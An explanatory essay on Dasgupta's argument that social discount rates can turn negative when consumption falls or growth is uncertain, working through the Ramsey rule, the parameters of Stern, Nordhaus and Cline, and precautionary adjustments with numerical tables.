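# Negative social discount rates: Dasgupta's argument and losses that come with low growth

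## What a social discount rate is and what a negative one means

A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a public decision-maker marks down future gains and losses to compare them with gains and losses today. Governments need one whenever the costs of a decision come early and the effects come late, as with nuclear waste or cuts in carbon emissions. For example, if a society knows that it will lose $1 million, in today's prices, in 100 years, the discount rate determines how much it should be willing to spend now to prevent that loss.

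The present value of a future loss is the amount today that society counts as equal in importance to that loss. To find it, an analyst multiplies the loss by a discount factor, which is what one unit at a given date is worth today. If the discount rate r is constant and compounds continuously, the discount factor t years from now is e^(−rt). Over 100 years, the factor is 0.018 at a rate of 4% a year, 0.368 at 1% and 2.718 at −1%. A $1 million loss 100 years from now therefore has a present value of about $18,000 at 4%, $368,000 at 1% and $2.7 million at −1%. When r is negative, the factor is above 1 and keeps rising with time, so at −1% the same loss 200 years from now has a present value of about $7.4 million.

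Many people find that last figure absurd at first. In *Discounting climate change*, the economist Partha Dasgupta (2008) remarks that people think of positive numbers when discount rates are mentioned, then asks whether the rate has to be positive. His answer depends on what is being discounted.

### Consumption and utility

The thing that loses or gains value with time, in this usage, is consumption: the goods and services people use, including in principle things like clean air that have no market price. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, define the social discount rate as the rate at which the social value of a marginal change in consumption declines as it moves further into the future. The full name is the consumption discount rate. Dasgupta puts the same idea as a swap. Society gives up one unit of consumption this year, and asks how much extra consumption next year's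 people must get for the exchange to be worth making. If the answer is 1.04 units, the rate is 4%. If 0.98 would do, the rate is −2%. ("Society" is his shorthand for whoever does the evaluating, who might be an official, a hired ethicist or a citizen deciding how to vote.)

Accepting 0.98 in return for 1 looks like a bad trade until one asks who receives it. Economists use the word utility for the well-being a person gets from consumption; Dasgupta prefers "felicity". They assume that marginal utility diminishes, meaning that an extra unit of consumption adds less to the well-being of someone who already has a lot. The usual formula for utility at consumption level c is

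U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or U(c) = ln c when η = 1.

Here η (eta), the elasticity of marginal utility, is a positive number that sets how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. At consumption level c, that value is c^(−η). With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone with twice the consumption, and four times as much to someone with half. A higher η therefore means a stronger aversion to inequality, and also to risk, because it gives more weight to outcomes that leave a person poor. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Discounting for climate change* that economists keep η the same at every level of consumption purely for mathematical convenience.

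Christian Gollier (2024) uses a thought experiment in his newcomer's guide, in *Discounting*, to show how η turns into a discount rate. Croesus consumes twice as much as John, and a policy would take a dollar from John and give Croesus some larger sum. People who did not know which of the two they would be might refuse unless Croesus got at least $4, which corresponds to η = 2. Suppose John lives today and Croesus lives 35 years from now, in an economy growing at 2% a year, so that consumption doubles in between. By the same judgement, $4 for Croesus is worth $1 today, which gives a discount rate of 4%. If consumption instead shrinks by 2% a year, the future person consumes half as much as the present one and is now in John's position. A dollar for him is worth $4 today, and the rate is −4%.

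Besides η, the rate depends on the growth rate of consumption per person, g, and on the rate of pure time preference, δ (delta), the yearly rate at which the evaluator discounts future utility itself. A positive δ can reflect impatience or the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy the utility. The Ramsey rule, named after a 1928 paper by the mathematician Frank Ramsey, is r = δ + ηg.

The rate r can be negative because future people will be poorer, even if the evaluator cares no more about them than about present people. Suppose δ = 0, so that a unit of utility counts the same whenever it occurs, and consumption falls by 1% a year for a century. People at the end of the century consume about 37% of what people consume today, and with η = 2 an extra dollar does each of them 7.4 times as much good, entirely because they are poorer. The rate can be negative even if the evaluator cares *less*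 about the future. With δ = 1%, η = 2 and consumption falling by 1% a year, r is 1% − 2% = −1%, the rate used to get the $2.7 million above. Favouring future people as such would require a negative δ, and Dasgupta allows only values of zero or more.

Discount rates are defined only for marginal losses, those too small to change how rich the people who bear them are. The rate measures the value of one more unit at the consumption level people would have had anyway. Suppose that level is 100 units and η is 2. Losing one unit does almost exactly the harm that the marginal value implies, but losing 50 does twice the harm it implies, because each unit lost makes the next one more valuable. A million-dollar loss spread over a country is marginal. For a change as large as the collapse of its economy, Greaves notes that one has to compare total well-being directly.

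The other limit is that a present value doesn't show whether there is a cheaper way to help the same people. The $2.7 million is the most consumption it would be worth giving up to prevent the loss. But if some safe fund returned 2% a year for a century, society could put $135,000 into it now and hand over the full million when the loss arrived. Such a fund might not exist in a world that was getting poorer. Greaves therefore separates the question of whether a project is better than consuming the money from the question of whether it is better than another investment. The Ramsey rule addresses only the first question.

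### The dispute that prompted Dasgupta's paper

Dasgupta, who held the Frank Ramsey chair of economics at Cambridge in 2006, had set out his main ideas about discounting in a book in 2001 and a lecture in 2002. A quarrel about climate policy prompted the 2008 paper.

In 2005 Gordon Brown, then the British chancellor, asked Sir Nicholas Stern to review the economics of climate change (Frank Ackerman, *Debating Climate Economics*, 2007). Stern had been chief economist at the World Bank and was not seen as a radical. The Stern Review, published in autumn 2006, called for strong and immediate action, at a cost of about 1% of global GDP a year. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had studied the subject for three decades, had long recommended a much more gradual approach, with light controls on carbon at first and tighter ones later.

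In a first response to the Review, Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, reported that one more ton of carbon did about $310 of damage in Stern's central case and about $13 in Nordhaus's work. Nordhaus got his figure from DICE, an integrated assessment model, which is a computer model that combines the economy, emissions, climate and damages. His own value of δ, an ethical parameter, started at 3% a year. When he ran DICE with Stern's value of 0.1% and left the climate science unchanged, the estimate rose more than tenfold, to about $150.

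Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that the Review's conclusions depended decisively on combining a near-zero time discount rate with a particular utility function. Martin Weitzman (2007) was also sceptical of the very low rate in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Literature*, though he thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they usually supposed.

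Jerry Taylor's *Dasgupta vs. Stern* (2006), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, presented Dasgupta's critique as an echo of Nordhaus's. But Dasgupta had little trouble with Stern's δ. He objected to Stern's choice of 1 for η, which he thought showed far too little concern for inequality. According to Dasgupta, a higher η could justify spending either more or less than Stern's 1%, depending on whether the downside risks of warming overwhelm the expected growth in consumption. A higher η is a reason to do less for future people if they are richer than us, but more if they may well be poorer. This implies that the discount rate could be negative, although he did not spell that out at the time.

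Dasgupta's 2008 paper begins with an imaginary citizen who has read three books on the economics of climate change, by Stern, Nordhaus and William Cline. Cline's 1992 study had reached conclusions much like Stern's. The citizen is confused because all three expect income per head to keep growing by something like 1–2% a year for a century and more, yet they disagree about what to do. Dasgupta puts Stern's growth forecast of 1.3% a year into the Ramsey rule with each author's ethical parameters and gets discount rates of 1.4% for Stern, 2.05% for Cline and 4.3% for Nordhaus. The present value of a loss 100 years away is 17 times smaller at 4.3% than at 1.4%.

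Dasgupta argues that one has to work out a discount rate from a view about justice and a forecast of consumption. The rate is neither a basic ethical principle nor something one can read off the market, and it "cannot be plucked from air". On his account, the three rates are all positive because all three authors forecast growth.

### Three routes below zero

The most direct cause of a negative social discount rate is a forecast fall in consumption. In Dasgupta's example, δ = 0, η = 2 and consumption declines by 1% a year, so r is −2% a year. He connects this example with people in the tropics, who are already very poor and stand to suffer greatly if climate change goes unchecked.

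Uncertainty about growth can also push the rate down, even when growth is expected on average. An evaluator who cannot rule out a decline must give weight to futures in which people are poor and an extra dollar does a great deal of good. This lowers the risk-free rate, which applies to future gains or losses whose size is certain even though growth is not. How far the rate falls depends on how likely the very bad futures are. A probability distribution is thin-tailed if the chance of an extreme outcome shrinks at least exponentially fast as the outcome gets more extreme, as in a bell curve. It is fat-tailed if that chance shrinks more slowly, so extreme outcomes remain a real possibility. Dasgupta proves that risk lowers the rate in a model with thin tails, but whether the rate falls below zero depends on the values used in the model.

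Dasgupta makes both of these arguments in his paper. A further argument, based on asset pricing theory, applies to losses that fall mainly in futures where people turn out poor. Investors will pay extra for an asset that pays out in hard times, much as people buy insurance. Preventing a loss that would strike in hard times is more valuable for the same reason, so the expected loss should get a lower discount rate than a certain loss. In an example by Gollier, expected growth is 2%, but the economy has a one-in-ten chance of shrinking by 1% a year forever. A sure benefit 100 years away gets a discount rate of 0.29% a year, while a benefit with the same expected size, most of which arrives if the economy shrinks, gets −1.40%.

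Dasgupta's paper has no such step, because the rate he derives under uncertainty applies to changes in consumption that are certain. The difference matters for anyone who cites him in support of a negative rate. The rate of −1.40% comes from an economy that most likely grows for the whole century, and it depends on the claim that the loss is larger when people are poorer, which his own examples never need.

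## Deriving the rate from a forecast: Dasgupta's proof for falling consumption

Dasgupta puts his consumption forecast into a very simple model. There is a single commodity, consumption, population stays constant, and a generation's well-being depends only on its average consumption. At this stage he also treats the forecast as certain. The forecast is what the evaluator expects to happen, given technology, household behaviour and government policy. It need not be the best path for society, so it can include a fall in consumption that nobody chose.

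### The proof

Total well-being, seen from today, is the sum of each year's utility, marked down at the rate of pure time preference δ:

W = U(C₀) + U(C₁)/(1+δ) + U(C₂)/(1+δ)² + …

Here C₀ is average consumption this year, C₁ is average consumption next year, and the sum runs on without end.

Dasgupta now makes two small changes to the forecast. He takes a little consumption away this year and gives some back next year, choosing the amounts so that W stays exactly the same. Call the changes ΔC₀ and ΔC₁. One is negative and the other positive. The effect of a small change on utility is the size of the change times marginal utility, U′, so W stays the same if

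U′(C₀)ΔC₀ + U′(C₁)ΔC₁/(1+δ) = 0.

In these symbols, the discount rate for the swap is r = −ΔC₁/ΔC₀ − 1, where the first minus sign is there because the two changes have opposite signs. Rearranging the equation above to find −ΔC₁/ΔC₀ gives

1 + r = (1+δ) × U′(C₀)/U′(C₁).

The same steps work for any two neighbouring years, because the extra discounting of utility cancels out.

This line is enough to determine the sign of the rate when δ = 0. If next year's people are poorer, U′(C₁) is larger than U′(C₀), so the ratio is less than 1 and r is negative. This holds for any utility function in which an extra unit always does more good for someone who has less.

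The shape matters only for the size of the rate. With the usual utility function, marginal utility is C^(−η), so the ratio becomes (C₁/C₀)^η. Since C₁/C₀ is one plus the growth rate g,

1 + r = (1+δ)(1+g)^η.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(1+r) = ln(1+δ) + η ln(1+g). For small x, ln(1+x) is close to x, so r ≈ δ + ηg, which is the Ramsey rule. The approximation improves as the time between the two dates shrinks, and it is exact in continuous time.

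In Dasgupta's example, consumption falls 1% a year, δ = 0 and η = 2. Suppose consumption is 100 this year and 99 next year, so the marginal utilities are 1/10,000 and 1/9,801. If society gives up one cent this year, next year's people need only 0.9801 of a cent to leave total well-being unchanged. The exact rate is therefore −1.99%, and the Ramsey rule gives −2%.

To value a loss many years away, an analyst multiplies the one-year discount factors together. The consumption levels between the first date and the last cancel, so the path consumption takes doesn't affect the result. With δ = 0, one unit at a later date is worth (C₀/C)^η today, where C₀ is consumption today and C is consumption at the later date.

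### A path that rises and then falls

In a later example of Dasgupta's, consumption per head grows by 0.5% a year for 50 years and then falls by 1% a year for 100 years. With δ = 0 and η = 3, the discount rate is 1.5% a year for the first 50 years and −3% a year after that. A dollar received at the end of the 150 years is worth a little over $9 today.

| Years from now | Consumption per head (today = 1) | Value today of $1 at that date |
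|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | $1.00 |
| 50 | 1.28 | $0.47 |
| 75 | 1.00 | $1.00 |
| 100 | 0.78 | $2.12 |
| 150 | 0.47 | $9.49 |

The yearly rate turns negative in year 50, but a loss counts for more than the same loss today only after year 75, when consumption drops back below today's level. A forecast that consumption will fall in the next century therefore doesn't give a far-future loss this extra weight unless people also end up poorer than we are.

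Applying a single average rate of −1.5% a year to the whole path gives the right value for year 150, but for year 50 it gives $2.12 instead of the correct $0.47.

*Intergenerational equity and discounting* (Tóth, 2000), a survey of the debate, explains why economists tend to distrust discount rates that change over time. Suppose an agency uses high rates for the near term and lower ones for the distant future, and restarts the schedule each time it reviews a project. A few decades later it will apply the high rates to years it once discounted at low rates, and may reverse its decision. Dasgupta's schedule avoids this because he uses the forecast to set a rate for each calendar date. If evaluators repeated the analysis in year 50 with the same forecast, they would use −3% from then on, as in the original analysis.

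### The growth rate at which r turns negative

By the Ramsey rule, r is negative exactly when g is below −δ/η. Any fall in consumption is therefore enough to make r negative when the rate of pure time preference, δ, is zero, but a positive δ requires a faster fall. The thresholds below use the parameters that Dasgupta reports for the three authors his imaginary citizen has been reading, and the last two columns show what happens if consumption falls by 1% a year.

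| Parameters | δ | η | r is negative if growth is below | r at −1% growth | Value today of $1 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5% | $4.48 |
| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | −3% | 2% | $0.14 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | −0.1% | −0.9% | $2.46 |
| Dasgupta's first example | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2% | $7.39 |

(Without the approximation, Nordhaus's threshold is −2.9%.)

Cline and Stern would both get negative rates from a fairly mild decline in consumption. With Nordhaus's parameters, the rate would turn negative only if consumption fell fast enough to halve about every 23 years. If consumption fell by 1% a year for a century, a dollar for one of the much poorer people at the end would still count as only 14 cents today. Nordhaus chose δ and η to fit market interest rates and observed growth, and he might well have chosen differently for a shrinking economy. But anyone who applies his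 1994 parameters to a forecast of decline will almost never get a negative rate.

The results split the same way when consumption rises and then falls. A dollar in year 150 is worth $3.08 today with Cline's parameters, $1.82 with Stern's and about 2 cents with Nordhaus's. So falling consumption gives a negative rate only if we also make the ethical judgement that δ is close to zero.

### Why δ and η pull in opposite directions

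When consumption is growing, raising δ and raising η both increase r. Dasgupta suspects that this is why some economists have taken a high δ as a sign of concern for equality. He thinks they were misled by looking only at forecasts in which consumption grows forever.

If consumption is falling, a higher η lowers the discount rate and a higher δ raises it. In Dasgupta's first example, r is −2%. Raising η from 2 to 3 lowers it to −3%. With η still at 2, raising δ from 0 to 2% brings the rate up to zero. A dollar for someone in 100 years then counts the same as a dollar for us, although that person is much poorer. In Dasgupta's words, a higher δ when consumption is falling implies "an ethical preference for even greater inequality".

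Dasgupta concludes from this that η is the index of how averse society should be to inequality in consumption. As a step towards this conclusion, he states that a larger η makes the absolute value of r larger whenever consumption is changing. This is slightly too strong. When consumption is falling, it is true for δ = 0 but can be false for a positive δ. If δ is 3% and consumption falls by 1% a year, raising η from 1 to 2 lowers r from 2% to 1%, which is closer to zero. His conclusion still holds, because a higher η always shifts weight towards whichever generation is poorer.

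A positive δ can also make decline look like the best choice. Dasgupta shows this in a simple model in which investment earns a constant return. Consumption on the best path grows if the return is higher than δ and shrinks if it is lower. For example, with a return of 1%, δ = 3% and η = 1, consumption on the best path falls by 2% a year. The discount rate along that path is 3% − 2% = 1%, which is positive even though each generation leaves the next one poorer.

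Dietz and Asheim (2011), in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, use a rule that Asheim had developed with Tapan Mitra to prevent discounting from justifying falling consumption. The evaluator discounts future utility as usual if the future will be better off than the present, but gives present utility no weight if the present is better off. When the return on investment is low, consumption falls over time under ordinary discounting but stays level under the new rule. The ethical case for the rule is that moving consumption from a rich present to a poor future can raise the undiscounted total of utility while also reducing inequality, so utilitarians and egalitarians should both approve.

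The rule seems too strong to me in one respect, though, because once we expect future people to be worse off, it doesn't account for how much a sacrifice harms people today.

The Ramsey rule with δ = 0 is milder, because it gives extra weight to a poorer future without ignoring our own losses.

### What a negative return has to do with it

Dasgupta had reached negative rates by a different argument in the 1990s, in *Intergenerational Equity, Social Discount Rates, and Global Warming* (Dasgupta, Mäler and Barrett, 1999). According to Tóth, they used a simple model of climate change to show that if consumption and production do environmental damage to others, the social rate of return on investment can be zero or negative while private returns are positive. They concluded that social discount rates can then be zero or negative too.

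Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a power plant costs $100 and pays its owners $105 a year later, while its emissions do $8 of damage to other people. The owners earn 5% and society earns −3%. In the 2008 paper, Dasgupta compares this kind of case with the familiar result that a good can sell for a positive price and still have a negative social value if using it harms other people enough.

Dasgupta gets from a negative return to a negative discount rate by proving that the consumption discount rate equals the return on investment when society is on the best path open to it. If the discount rate were lower than the return, society would gain by saving a little more, which would shift consumption from the present to the future, speed up growth, and raise the discount rate until the two matched. If the discount rate were higher, society would gain by saving less. Off the best path, the two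 can differ. Dasgupta noted in 2008 that under business as usual the discount rate could be positive for a time even while the social return is negative.

The 1999 result therefore shows that positive market returns don't prove the discount rate is positive, but not that unchecked warming makes the rate negative today. For an economy that isn't on its best path, the evaluator still needs the consumption forecast.

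The other contributors to the book were mostly unconvinced that negative rates mattered much in practice. Paul Portney, one of its editors, reports in Resources for the Future's *Time and Money* that they agreed almost unanimously on discounting at some positive rate, and that the few who could imagine a zero or negative rate thought it would be rare.

Tóth adds that the 1999 chapter rejects special low rates for environmental projects. This fits the proof, because the negative rate under falling consumption applies to any future unit of consumption, whether it comes from a wetland or a road. By contrast, the chapter *Discounting, ethics, and options for maintaining biodiversity and ecosystem integrity* recommends using a variety of rates, including zero and negative ones, depending on the period, the uncertainty and the scope of the project.

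Dasgupta returned to the subject in *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2024), the book edition of the 2021 Dasgupta Review. Like the 2008 paper, Chapter 10 separates discounting in "arbitrary futures", which need not be the best ones, from social rates of return on investment, with a section on each. Another section covers whether environmental projects should get lower discount rates.

*Cost Benefit Analysis*, a set of critical online notes, complains that Dasgupta chooses a positive rate in that chapter. According to the notes, he argues that well-chosen investments earn positive returns, so refusing to discount would force the present generation into excessive poverty. The notes object that he simply assumes these returns, which is an objection to his forecast. If investment is productive and consumption grows, the Ramsey rule gives a positive rate, which is consistent with his earlier example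 of decline.

### Could consumption per head really fall?

Dasgupta says that friends in the US find examples with negative growth unrealistic. He answers that a number of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had negative growth between 1970 and 2000, and asks what discount rates their governments should have used in 1970 if their forecasts had been roughly correct.

With the parameters of Dasgupta's first example, a government that in 1970 expected consumption per head to fall by 1% a year should have counted a dollar arriving in 2000 as $1.82. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks decline lasting decades is impossible, but it is weaker evidence about the whole world over a century. Output per head for sub-Saharan Africa as a whole was roughly flat over those 30 years, so the answer depends on particular countries. It also depends on a forecast that officials in 1970 may not have had. If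 they expected growth, the same formula would have given a positive rate.

Global forecasts usually start from growth in output, which can hide a fall in consumption. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Ramsey discounting calls for subtracting climate damages from economic growth rates*, point out that g in the Ramsey rule is the growth of consumption, which is what people have left after climate damage. They were criticising a 2017 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that recommended using growth in output per head. They think the Ramsey rule still works with the right growth rate, whereas Geoffrey Heal had argued that climate damage makes it inapplicable.

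The correction is small in their example. They use the Academies' parameters, δ = 1.1% and η = 0.88, and assume that each degree of warming costs 1.2% of output. This is an estimate for the United States, which they apply to the whole world for illustration. Warming of 5°C by 2100 then costs 6% of output. With output growing by 1% a year, the discount rate falls from 1.98% to 1.92%, and the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide rises by about 3.4%. With δ = 0.1% and η = 4, the increase ranges from 3.4% to 13.1%.

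Damage on this scale is far too small to make the rate negative. If output grows by 1% a year for a century, it will be 2.7 times today's level, so damage would have to take 63% of it to leave people poorer than we are. At Stern's growth rate of 1.3%, damage would have to take 73%. The yearly rate can turn negative well before damage reaches those levels if damage is rising fast. If it rose from 6% to 50% of output over 50 years, consumption would fall by about 0.3% a year even with output growing by 1% a year.

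Dietz and Asheim used the 2007 version of DICE, Nordhaus's integrated assessment model, to estimate how likely such outcomes are. Without climate damage, consumption per head in the model rises from $6,667 in 2005 to $26,159 in 2105 and more than $80,000 in 2205. Damage would have to take about three-quarters of output in 2105 to bring consumption per head back to its 2005 level.

They then let eight uncertain parameters vary and ran the model 1,000 times. For two of the eight, they departed from Nordhaus's own risk analysis because they thought it made extreme outcomes too unlikely. The first is how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Nordhaus's distribution gives warming of 6.3°C or more a probability of about 0.1%, and theirs gives it about 3%. The second is how fast damage grows with temperature. On Nordhaus's formula, 5°C of warming reduces output by 6%, and about 18°C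 halves it. On theirs, the central case is only a little worse at 5°C, but output is halved at about 11°C, and at about 6°C in the worst draws.

Even so, the chance that consumption per head would fall from one decade to the next was very small. During this century, that chance was almost the same whether or not the world cut emissions. In the 22nd century, it rose significantly under business as usual but stayed broadly steady if policy limited carbon dioxide to 1.5 or 2 times its pre-industrial level. The strictest policy temporarily made a fall more likely because its initial cost was high.

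Climate damage wasn't the only cause of the falls, because Dietz and Asheim also let productivity growth vary. Its starting value averaged 0.92% a year with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, which gives about a 1% chance that productivity was shrinking at the start, before any damage.

These runs may understate the danger, because the model has a single average person for the whole world and so can't show a decline in the tropics that growth elsewhere conceals. They may also overstate what the danger means for discounting, because Dietz and Asheim counted any fall in consumption between two decades. A world that is ten times as rich as today and then loses a fifth of its consumption would count, although a dollar for its people would still be worth far less than a dollar for us.

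The runs also show that the rate depends on the policy in the forecast. Kelleher and Wagner say that the right growth rate is that of the path an extra ton of carbon dioxide would disturb. Suppose consumption would fall under business as usual but keep growing if the world cut emissions sharply. If δ is near zero, the first ton cut should then get a negative discount rate. After enough cuts, the forecast no longer shows a decline, and the rate on further cuts becomes positive. Applying the business-as-usual rate to every ton therefore cannot justify the whole programme.

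In DICE's most likely forecast, people become much richer, and a small chance of decline does not affect a discount rate calculated from that forecast alone.

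## Allowing for uncertain growth

That small chance of decline affects the rate only if the evaluator averages over all possible futures, weighting each by its probability. Suppose people a century from now will consume either 80 units each or 120, with equal chances. With η = 2, an extra unit does 56% more good at 80 than at 100, and 31% less good at 120. On average it does 13% more good than if everyone were sure to consume 100.

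A bad surprise about growth outweighs an equally large good one because the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster and faster as people get poorer. Economists call this property prudence. Keynes suggested in 1930 that people want to save more when their future income is less certain. In *The long run discount rate controversy*, Gollier and Hammitt (2014) apply the same reasoning to a whole society and conclude that it should use a lower discount rate when growth is uncertain.

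### The precautionary term

To get a formula, economists usually assume that consumption is lognormal. Under this assumption, each year's log growth, ln(C₁/C₀), comes from the same normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the volatility of growth), and one year's growth has no effect on the next.

The value today of one sure unit at date t is

e^(−δt) × E[(C_t/C₀)^(−η)],

where E means the average over all futures. Over t years, total log growth follows a bell curve with mean μt and variance σ²t. For any bell curve x with mean m and variance v, the average of e^(ax) is e^(am + ½a²v). Putting in a = −η gives an average of e^(−ημt + ½η²σ²t), so the sure unit is worth e^(−(δ + ημ − ½η²σ²)t) today. The yearly rate is therefore

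risk-free rate = δ + ημ − ½η²σ².

The first two terms are the Ramsey rule, and the last is the precautionary term. A loss whose size depends on how rich people turn out to be needs a further adjustment for its consumption beta.

Some authors write the last term as ½η(η+1)σ² because they measure growth differently. If consumption rises by 20% one year and falls by 20% the next, the average percentage change is zero, yet people end up 4% poorer. Average log growth includes that loss, so it is lower than the expected percentage change, g. For lognormal consumption, g = μ + ½σ², and substituting this gives

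risk-free rate = δ + ηg − ½η(η+1)σ².

Gollier and Hammitt use this version, as does van der Ploeg's *Discounting and Climate Policy* (2020). With δ = 0, η = 2, μ = 1.5% and σ = 3%, the first version gives 3% − 0.18% and the second gives 3.09% − 0.27%, so both come to 2.82%.

Problems arise only if someone combines the growth rate from one version with the last term from the other. Dasgupta defines growth as a percentage change but uses the ½η²σ² term, which strictly belongs with log growth. With η = 2, this mismatch changes the discount rate by only 0.09 percentage points at a volatility of 3%, but by 1.4 points at 12%.

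### How much volatility it takes

Gollier and Hammitt put the volatility of consumption growth in western countries at around 3% a year over the last century. With μ = 1.5%, the precautionary term then lowers the rate by only 0.18 percentage points. With van der Ploeg's volatility of 3.6%, it lowers the rate by 0.26 points. Weitzman, in his 2007 review of Stern, assumes a volatility of 2%, which lowers a 6% rate to 5.9%.

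When δ = 0, the rate is negative only if σ is greater than √(2μ/η). With μ = 1.5% and η = 2, this is about 12%, four times the recorded volatility of 3%. In an economy that volatile, there is an 11% chance that people will be poorer in a century than they are today. At 3%, the chance is about one in 3.5 million. A higher η could also make the rate negative, but with σ at 3% it would have to be above 33, and most economists choose a value between 1 and 4.

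Using separate numbers for aversion to inequality and aversion to risk can produce a bigger effect. Van der Ploeg gives a formula in which the precautionary term is ½(1+η) times risk aversion times σ², with η measuring only aversion to inequality between generations. If η is 2 and risk aversion is 5, a volatility of 3% lowers the rate by 0.68 percentage points, and with expected growth of 1.5% the rate turns negative at a volatility of 6.3%. But he also reports an objection by Kenneth Arrow and colleagues that economists developed such preferences to explain how people save in financial markets, which may not be a good reason to use them for public decisions.

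The bell curve also leaves out disasters. Gollier and Hammitt cite the economist Robert Barro, who argues that the smooth American record understates the risk of disaster, since Germany, Japan and France each lost around 60% of GDP in the Second World War. Van der Ploeg gives Barro's figures: a 1.7% annual chance of a disaster that destroys 29% of consumption on average, ordinary volatility of 2%, and expected annual growth of 2% with disasters included. With δ = 0, these figures imply a risk-free rate of about 2.1% if η = 3 and −1.8% if η = 4.

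An economy that will most likely grow can therefore have a negative discount rate even for a sure loss, without any change in its long-run trend. The result depends heavily on η because the worst few disasters account for most of the effect. The calculation also treats every loss as permanent, although Germany and Japan grew quickly after the Second World War.

### Dasgupta's random returns

Dasgupta wants the uncertainty to come from production, so he returns to his simple model in which investment earns a constant return and makes the return random, following a 1969 paper by David Levhari and T. N. Srinivasan. Wealth in this model includes machines, skills and natural assets. Each year society keeps a share s of its wealth and consumes the rest. The wealth it keeps is multiplied by R, which is one plus that year's return. The logarithm of R is drawn independently each year from a bell curve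 with mean m and standard deviation σ.

Levhari and Srinivasan showed that the best plan saves the same share, s, of wealth every year. Consumption then grows by the factor sR, where R is the gross return on capital, so it is exactly as volatile as that return.

Dasgupta gives the risk-free rate in terms of consumption growth, as in the formula above. One can go a step further and write it in terms of the return on capital, which he doesn't do but which follows from his equations. On the best plan, society gains nothing by investing one more unit. The R units it would get next year, valued by how much good they do, must be worth exactly one unit today:

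s^(−η) × E[R^(1−η)] / (1+δ) = 1.

A sure unit next year is worth

s^(−η) × E[R^(−η)] / (1+δ).

Dividing the second expression by the first removes both s and δ, and leaves E[R^(−η)] / E[R^(1−η)]. By the rule for bell curves, this equals e^(−(m + ½σ² − ησ²)). Since m + ½σ² is the logarithm of one plus the expected return r̄,

risk-free rate = ln(1+r̄) − ησ².

With r̄ = 4% and η = 3, the rate turns negative once volatility σ exceeds about 11.4% a year. The table shows the model's other results as volatility rises, using Dasgupta's δ of 0.1%.

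| Volatility of returns | Risk-free rate | Share of output saved | Expected growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 32% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 3.7% | 34% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 38% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 58% | 2.3% |
| 12% | −0.4% | 69% | 2.8% |
| 15% | −2.8% | 90% | 3.6% |

(Above a volatility of about 16%, the model has no best policy at all.)

In this model, society chooses how much to save and growth follows from that choice, whereas the Ramsey rule takes growth as given. The rate of pure time preference, δ, drops out of the formula because a higher δ also makes society save less, which slows growth and lowers the risk-free rate by as much as δ raises it. A higher η always lowers the risk-free rate here, even when consumption is growing.

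At the 11.4% threshold, the best plan in the saving column saves 65% of output, far more than almost any real country does, so the threshold should be treated with care. Dasgupta says his analysis extends to economies that aren't on their best path. If society saves only 25% of its output, expected growth is 1% a year, and with δ = 0.1% and η = 3 the risk-free rate turns negative at a volatility of about 7%. A society that saves too little leaves its descendants more exposed to a run of bad years, so a sure unit is worth more to them.

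Even a volatility of 7% is more than twice the historical figure of 3%. Consumption in the model is as volatile as the return on capital, so with volatility at 3%, the risk-free rate is 3.7% on the best path and about 2.5% for the society that saves a quarter of its output.

### When the trend itself is uncertain

These calculations all assume that the evaluator knows the average growth rate and is unsure only about the fluctuations around it. Fluctuations in different years partly cancel out over a century, but a mistake about the average has the same effect every year.

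Suppose the evaluator's best guess for the trend is still 1.5%, but the true trend could be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The variance of total log growth after t years is now σ²t + (0.01)²t². The second part grows with the square of time, because a trend one point too low costs 10% of consumption after 10 years and about 63% after a century. With η = 2 and σ = 3%, the risk-free rate for a loss t years away is

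2.82% − 0.02% × t.

The average discount rate over the whole period between now and the loss reaches zero at 141 years. The rate for discounting from one year to the next falls twice as fast and turns negative after about 70 years, when the value today of a future dollar starts to rise with how far away it is.

| Years from now | Average risk-free rate | Value today of a sure $1 | Growth trend that carries most weight |
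|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.82% | $0.40 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.82% | $0.44 | −0.5% |
| 141 | 0 | $1.00 | −1.3% |
| 200 | −1.18% | $10.59 | −2.5% |
| 300 | −3.18% | about $13,900 | −4.5% |

Each possible trend contributes to the value its probability multiplied by how much good an extra dollar would do, and the last column shows the trend around which these contributions cluster. At 141 years, the zero rate depends mostly on futures in which consumption shrinks by about 1.3% a year, leaving people with about a sixth of what we have. The chance of a trend that bad or worse is about one in 400.

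The value at year 300 comes from an economy that shrinks by 4.5% a year throughout, leaving people with about a millionth of today's consumption. Nobody could live on that. The trend is also six standard deviations below the best guess, so its probability depends more on the shape of the bell curve than on anything we know about economies. The figures for 50 and 100 years are much more credible.

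Gollier proved in 2008 that if beliefs about trend growth are normally distributed, the discount rate falls in a straight line, without limit, as the time horizon lengthens. Gollier and Hammitt avoid this by assuming that trend growth cannot be below some lowest plausible value. The rate for very distant losses then approaches the rate that would apply if trend growth were certain to equal that value. With η = 2 and σ = 3%, that long-run rate is negative if the lowest value is below about 0.1% a year.

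How soon the rate turns negative depends on the probability of the bad trend. In one of their examples, the trend is either 0% or 4%, with equal chances. The rate starts at 3.82%, drops below zero after about 385 years and eventually falls to −0.18%. If the trend is instead either −1% or 5%, the rate drops below zero after only about 31 years, although few people would put a 50% chance on permanent decline. In the example from Gollier's newcomer's guide, which has a one-in-ten chance of permanent decline, the risk-free rate turns negative after about 115 years.

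Gollier and Hammitt recommend a risk-free rate that falls from around 4% for the near future to around 1% for the most distant. With η = 2 and σ = 3%, an eventual rate of 1% means that the worst plausible growth trend is about 0.6% a year. Anyone who thinks lasting decline is a real possibility should use a lower rate than theirs.

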